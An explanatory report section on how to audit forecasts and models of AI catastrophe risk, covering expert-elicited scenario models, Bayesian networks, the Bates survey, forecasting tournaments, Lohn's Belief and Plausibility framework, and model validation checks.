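Suppose a panelist believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The panelist expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. LEAP scores answers by squared error, so the panelist's best answer is the expected share of the panel choosing "rapid", which is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. For a panelist with the same expectations about the panel, 23% is the best answer only if they believe that rapid progress has a 4% chance.

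An auditor who combined the 23% with the median risks of 10% and 2%, and treated all other progress as slow, would get a total risk of 3.8%. Replacing the 23% with 4% would give 2.3%. Neither total is reliable, because nobody knows which question the panelists had in mind, and at least one has said that he misread it.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report but defended the question. A prediction about votes can be scored in 2030 even if people disagree about whether progress was rapid. As titotal suggests, the institute could ask panelists directly for the probability of each scenario, and then for the vote they expect under each one. An auditor would then have each panelist's scenario probabilities and a prediction to score. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports separate LEAP forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI)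 will arrive. If the institute linked those forecasts to each person's risk estimates, an auditor could use arrival dates as the scenarios.

### Models whose numbers come from experts

Without past AI catastrophes to learn from, modellers base their models on causes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two approaches, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts.

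A scenario model describes one route to harm. In Murray and colleagues' method, the expected harm depends on how often someone attempts an attack, the chance that an attempt succeeds at every step, and the damage if it does. Historical data supply a baseline. Experts then use an AI system's test scores to estimate how much the system would change each number. The modellers fit a probability distribution to these estimates and run many simulations to get a range of results.

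Small changes in the experts' answers can greatly change the model's prediction. Suppose there are 100 attempted attacks a year, and each must get through five steps with a 30% chance of success at each step. The model then predicts 0.24 successful attacks a year. If the experts say that AI raises the chance of success at each step to 40%, the prediction becomes 1.02, more than four times as high.

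Most current models also assume that the inputs are independent, although an AI system that is good at one step is probably good at others. Suppose each of the five steps has a 50% chance of success on average. If the steps are independent, an attempt succeeds 3.1% of the time. But if the AI system is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance at every step, or weak, with a 10% chance, an attempt succeeds 29.5% of the time. Modelling these dependencies is laborious, because five inputs have ten pairs that might be related and ten inputs have 45.

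A Bayesian network represents many causes at once. Each variable is a node, arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes' values. The network can include defences as well as attacks, and modellers can update it when new evidence arrives. But the tables grow quickly as causes are added. A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and in a field with few data, experts have to supply most of them. A standard network also can't contain feedback loops, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other.

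Both kinds of model depend on elicited numbers, so comparing an expert's estimate with a model's tests whether the two are consistent, not whether either is accurate. If an expert says 4% and a model built from that expert's own answers gives 1%, either the expert's answers are inconsistent or the expert has in mind a route to catastrophe that the model omits. The second explanation is quite likely, because the workshop participants thought many current models covered only some of the possible routes and so gave lower bounds. If the model was built from other experts' answers, the gap shows only that experts disagree. Using language models as the experts adds a circularity, because they resemble the systems whose risks they are estimating.

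*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) reports a survey that allows such a comparison. The survey asked 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, for the probability of each of six steps to a catastrophe. The steps were adapted from an earlier report by Joseph Carlsmith. Each probability is conditional on the invention of AGI and on the previous steps having happened.

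| Step | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gains the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower humanity permanently | 57.0% | 75.9% |
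| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| All six multiplied | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct estimate of the total | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The direct estimates are higher than the products by 0.27 in log-odds for all respondents and 0.42 for the experts. Those differences are small compared with a gap of 5.34, so people's overall estimates were fairly consistent with their answers about the steps.

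An auditor can also divide the gap between two groups' forecasts among the steps of a chain without knowing any outcomes, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The experts' product is 1.58 times the figure for all respondents. The fifth step, whether AGI would disempower humanity, accounts for about 62% of the logarithm of that ratio, and the third step for another 22%. The experts were therefore more worried mainly because they doubted that people could contain a dangerous system.

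### How uncertain inputs change the headline

The survey's best-known result is a risk of 1.6%, less than a tenth of the 18.7% in the table. Bates obtained it by simulating 5,000 forecasts, each made by picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying the answers. A single very low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are. Just over half of the simulated forecasts were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher.

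The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds in these forecasts, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result back to a probability. The ordinary average of the forecasts was about 9.6%, so the choice of average changes the headline figure by a factor of about six.

The objection to the geometric mean is that it isn't the probability of catastrophe. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. By the scenario formula, the total risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.1%, while the geometric mean is about 0.2%. About 51 in a thousand such situations would end in catastrophe, but someone using the geometric mean would expect about two.

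Averaging log-odds is a reasonable way to combine different people's forecasts of the same event. But Bates interprets the simulated forecasts as worlds we might be living in, and only the ordinary average gives the right probability across possible worlds. Bates accepts that people can dispute the choice of average and puts more emphasis on the spread. Finding out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world would be more useful than refining either average.

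Uncertainty about independent inputs doesn't lower the ordinary average of their product, because that average equals the product of the inputs' averages. The 18.7% is higher than 9.6% because the survey averaged the answers to each step as odds, which gives more weight to answers close to 100%.

Mixing different people's answers lowers the average if people who give a high answer to one step tend to give high answers to the others. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers together instead gave an ordinary average of 17.3% and a geometric mean of 2.3%, although missing answers may explain part of the difference. Bates describes the method as "incredibly brittle" when inputs are correlated.

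One survey can yield a headline estimate anywhere from 1.6% to 17.3%, a range of 2.55 in log-odds, depending on how the answers are averaged. An auditor who treated one of these figures as the model's estimate could therefore create or remove a gap larger than the 1.42 in the running example by choosing a different average.

### Does a good short-term record help?

If nobody can score forecasts of catastrophe, an auditor might trust the people who did best on questions that have been settled. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was designed partly to test this idea. It asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table shows the probabilities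 they gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives the four results a joint probability about 65 times as high for the experts as for the superforecasters. The four results all measure how fast AI was improving, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and the ratio favours the experts less strongly than it would if the results were independent.

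The experts did worse on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. The median expert forecast that direct air capture would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have expected more change in general than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

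The two groups were about equally accurate over all the settled questions. Individuals in both groups did better than members of the public but did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

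Short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, including the risk from AI, so an auditor can't use the tournament to favour either the high or the low estimates. However, 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, so skill may still be relevant. If only 30% of the variation in accuracy scores reflects lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.30 would show up as about 0.16. With 169 people, that is only about two standard errors from zero.

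The settled questions also bear mostly on disagreements about which scenario will occur. Someone who gave the Olympiad result a 2% chance has a reason to raise their probability of rapid progress, but has learned much less about whether rapid progress leads to catastrophe. More of the tournament's questions, including several on AI, will be settled in 2030, but those on long-term risk will remain open.

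### Belief and Plausibility

A probability of 25% can come from plenty of evidence on both sides or from hardly any evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that ignorance is the main source of uncertainty about AI catastrophes and that a single probability hides it. He gives the example of a six-sided die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three unknown sides. The Belief in rolling a star, which measures the evidence for it, is 1/6 because one side is known to have a star. Its Plausibility, which measures what the evidence doesn't rule out, is 4/6 because two sides are known to be blank. Someone who used only the three known sides would put the probability at 1/3.

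Lohn represents an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). He calculates the probability as C / (C + N). An expert with 0.25, 0.75 and 0 gives a probability of 25%, and so does one with 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, although the first has all the relevant evidence and the second has almost none.

Lohn applies this to the gap between the concerned group (about 25%) and the skeptics (about 0.1%). Both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. The skeptics would then assign 0.4995 against catastrophe and 0.5 to ignorance, while the concerned group would assign 0.0015 and 0.998. They would agree on the evidence for catastrophe but disagree on the evidence against it and on how much they don't know. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked either group for these values.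 Lohn recommends that policymakers continue to ask for probabilities but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe.

Combining several experts' answers is harder. Suppose two independent experts assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe. If they assign the rest to "don't know", their combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%, with a Plausibility of 100%. If they assign the rest to safety, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that having rules with such different results is an important shortcoming.

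The 4.2% is a poor guide for rare events because the rule implicitly starts from even odds, so it counts both forecasts as evidence of safety simply because they are below 50%. If the base rate were 1%, experts who independently arrived at 15% and 20% would both have found evidence of danger, and the combined probability would be 81%.

Decision-makers also still need a single probability or a rule for acting on a range. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million, so it is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 2%. An expert's Belief of 0.1% and Plausibility of 99.7% don't settle whether to buy it, because 2% lies between them. Lohn's formula converts these numbers to a probability of 25%, while another common convention, dividing the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, gives 49.9%. Jackson and colleagues, who include Lohn, argue that quantitative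 models make it possible to compare risks and set measurable limits on them.

In an audit, the extra questions are most useful for deciding where to look for more evidence. If two experts both say 4%, the one who reports 99% ignorance might change that estimate a lot after reading another report, while the one who reports little ignorance probably won't. The auditor should therefore ask the first expert what they would most like to know.

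### Validating models without catastrophes

Modellers of AI catastrophes have no record of such events to check their models against, whereas insurers can check a flood model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that waiting for such a record would defeat the purpose of the models. The workshop participants considered validation one of the least developed parts of the field, and they proposed several partial checks but did not agree on a standard.

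Sensitivity analysis shows how much the result depends on each input. Suppose experts' answers for one step of an attack range from 10% to 90%, and their answers for every other step range from 40% to 60%. The first step can then change the result by a factor of 9, while each of the others can change it by a factor of only 1.5, so more research on the first step would help most. A related check is whether the inputs rank the same in importance when different experts supply the numbers. A model can pass both checks and still be wrong, for example because it leaves out the most likely route to harm.

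Participants also expected the field to need several models. Similar results from models with different assumptions are somewhat reassuring, provided the models don't all draw on the same experts. Models that give different estimates of a risk may still give the same result for which safeguard would reduce it most, which is enough for some decisions. Setting a safety limit requires more, because a model that covers only some routes to harm can't show that the total risk is below the limit.

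Modellers can also keep a register of every assumption, with the evidence for it and how confident they are in it. A new AI system, a new kind of attack or a surprising test result would then prompt them to revise the assumptions it affects. The participants thought that, for the reviews to be credible, an organisation should not audit an AI developer it provides services to.

Experiments can test a model's individual inputs directly. Suppose a model assumes that access to an AI system doubles a novice's chance of completing one step of a cyberattack, from 10% to 20%. Researchers could give the system to a random half of a group of novices and compare the two halves' success rates. With about 200 people in each half, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.
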